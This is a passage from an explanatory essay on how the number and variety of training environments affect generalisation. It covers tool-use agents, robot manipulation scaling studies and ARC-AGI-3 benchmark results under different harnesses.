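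For the starting model in the table, adding the extra text raised total success in the environments it hadn't trained in by 6% to 33%, depending on where it trained. After WebShop training with the extra text, success in ALFWorld was 25.8%, above its level before any reinforcement learning, but success in Sokoban and SciWorld remained below that level. The method is close to domain randomisation in robotics, and the results suggest that a developer can get some of the benefit of a new environment by making an old one messier.

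What the model had learned earlier also affected how much it lost. The model in the table had first imitated recorded attempts from every environment except Sokoban. It lost much less in those environments than the other starting model, which had no such training. After Sokoban training, its success in WebShop fell by 11% of its starting value, compared with 56% for the other model. But it was more vulnerable to losses in Sokoban, which its earlier training had not covered. After WebShop training, its success in Sokoban fell by 36%, while the other model's rose by 2%.

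Liu and colleagues' results don't contradict *RLVE*, because they didn't train a model in two or three environments at once. Their results show how much a model can lose by training in one environment, but not how many others it would need to prevent the loss.

### More environments or better ones

*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that for agents that use software tools. Its system searches online for descriptions of real services, writes working imitations with their own databases, and tests them. It produced 85 environments with 842 tools, in areas such as travel, finance and office work. Training in these environments raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, from 33.5 to 48.5 on a test of using tools over several turns of conversation.

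When the team repeated the training with random sets of 50 and 75 environments, scores rose with the number of environments for all three models. The gain from 50 to 75 was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which Xu and colleagues read as diminishing returns, perhaps because the later environments overlap with earlier ones. But the first step adds 25 environments and the second adds ten, so the second gain would be only 40% as large as the first even if every environment were equally useful. Diminishing returns are plausible because they are common elsewhere, but three points so close together are poor evidence for them.

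The comparison with other teams' collections says more about the value of numbers. These are Qwen3-4B's scores:

| Environments in the collection | Training tasks | Tool use over several turns | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.5 | 24.1 |
| 85 (*EnvFactory*) | 2,575 | 48.5 | 30.8 |
| 191 | 11,572 | 45.0 | 29.6 |
| 526 | 3,315 | 40.8 | 25.5 |

The largest collection helped least. The teams also used different training methods, and with a larger and a smaller model the collection of 191 did better than *EnvFactory* on the tool-use test, though not on average score. Even so, the number of environments is evidently a poor guide to how much a model will gain from them. A developer would learn more from how differently the environments behave and whether their tasks resemble real requests. To make their tasks more realistic, Xu and colleagues rewrote them so that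 users left out details or referred to them vaguely, as people do.

### Robots in new places

Training a robot in a new environment requires somebody to go there. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Fanqi Lin and colleagues measured how many environments a robot arm must train in. People used a hand-held gripper to demonstrate simple tasks, such as pouring water and putting a computer mouse in its place, in many rooms and with different objects. The team collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials with real robots.

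They found that performance in unseen rooms followed a power law. If $N$ is the number of training places, the shortfall from a perfect score is roughly

$$cN^{-\beta}$$

where $c$ and $\beta$ depend on the task. Suppose that $\beta$ is a half. A robot with a shortfall of 40% after training in four places would then have one of 20% after 16 places and 10% after 64. Each halving needs four times as many places, so progress slows, but there is no sharp threshold to cross.

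The number of demonstrations mattered much less. Beyond about 50 in each place, more demonstrations added little, while a new room with a new object still helped. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting about 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places. Four people gathered enough data for two tasks in one afternoon, and the robots then succeeded in about 90% of trials in new rooms with new objects.

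Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, got a similar result in 2025 with longer household jobs. Its model π0.5 controlled wheeled robots with two arms, which put dishes in a sink, tidied clothes and made beds. The company varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104 and tested the robots in rooms that weren't in that data. Performance rose with the number of places, and with 104 the model did about as well as one that had also trained on data from the test rooms. Since that comparison model still made mistakes, most of the remaining failures probably weren't caused by unfamiliar surroundings.

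But about 98% of the examples in π0.5's first stage of training came from sources other than the 104 places, including other kinds of robot and images and text from the web. When the company left out the data from other robots, π0.5 did clearly worse in new rooms. Leaving out the web data made less difference to the chores but made the robots worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object when asked to. So about a hundred homes were enough for a model that had already learned a great deal elsewhere, as V-JEPA 2 had from internet video.

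### Robots with new tasks

Both studies tested familiar tasks in new places. Lin and colleagues trained a separate network for each task, so the network that could pour water in new kitchens couldn't fold a towel, even in a kitchen where it had trained.

It might be possible to collect data for every common task. If an afternoon is four hours, Lin and colleagues' four collectors spent a combined eight hours on each task. A thousand tasks of the same difficulty would take 8,000 hours, or four to five years of work for one person. That would cost little compared with what AI companies spend on software environments. Long or delicate jobs would cost much more, and the robot would still be unable to help when its owner asked for a task it hadn't been trained on.

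In April 2026 Physical Intelligence claimed some progress on unlisted tasks with a later model, π0.7. The best-known example is cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. The company reportedly found only two relevant episodes in its robot data, a robot pushing an air fryer shut and a robot putting a plastic bottle into one. π0.7 made a passable attempt without help and succeeded when a person talked it through the task step by step.

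The robot combined familiar movements, pulling out a drawer, putting in a potato and closing the drawer, to use an unfamiliar air fryer. Bingyi Kang and colleagues' video generators also did much better on new combinations of familiar objects than on speeds outside their training range. The spoken instructions gave the robot the order of the steps, which is a large part of knowing how to do the job. A robot that can follow such instructions is still far more useful than one that needs 1,600 demonstrations. But the company chose its own examples, and a task that requires a new movement, such as tying a surgical knot, would be a harder test than the air fryer.

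### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to make everything except the controls unfamiliar to the player. ARC Prize released this set of small games in March 2026. The games come with no instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*), so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People have solved every game in the set, and ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for official scores.

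The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took, then squares the result. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline scores 1% for that level, so a model can complete some levels and still have a very low total.

The best models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 started near zero and rose within months. ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark reports a top score of 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6, around its release. In July ARC Prize measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

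The two scores come from the same model with the same weights, but the harnesses differ in what the model can carry from one request to the next. On the standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The higher-scoring adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none.

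An improvement of 37 points without any change to the weights can't come from broader training data. It suggests that Astra had already worked out much of what it needed during a game and then lost it between requests, which is the weakness of written notes in general. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The fairer figure for comparing companies is 62.7%, because it comes from the standard harness, which is the same for every model. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra's score is still eight times Sol's.

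### Faster learning or practice on similar games

Some of the evidence favours faster learning. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra turned what it saw into short logical rules about how a game worked, and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. A player who was recalling similar games would have less need to write down the rules of a new one. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the advance was partly in how efficiently the model learns to solve new environments.

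Yet practice on similar games could produce the same behaviour. ARC Prize published example games along with the benchmark, so any developer could have written a program to generate thousands more in the same style. There was enough time to do this in the months between the scores of 0.50% and 62.7%. OpenAI's public summary of Astra's training data doesn't list the environments the company used for reinforcement learning. Practice on the published games alone would probably not have been enough. ARC Prize reports that an entrant in its competition on the benchmark called results on the public games an unreliable guide to the leaderboard. Practice on a much larger and more varied collection might carry over better, as it did in Procgen and XLand.

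The two explanations are compatible, because an agent can learn how to work out hidden rules by practising thousands of games with different ones. DeepMind's later XLand agents acquired this skill and could adapt to an unfamiliar game within a few attempts. If Astra learned it the same way, it does learn new games quickly, and the breadth of its training is the reason. It would still be uncertain whether the skill helps only in small games with visible pieces and a few possible actions, or also with something like a badly documented accounting program.

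The benchmark counts only the actions a model takes within each game, whereas Chollet's definition of intelligence also counts earlier practice against the model. By that definition, if Astra practised on a million generated games, it would rank far below a person who has played a few dozen, even if it needed fewer actions to solve a level. The number of generated games Astra practised on, if any, is not public.
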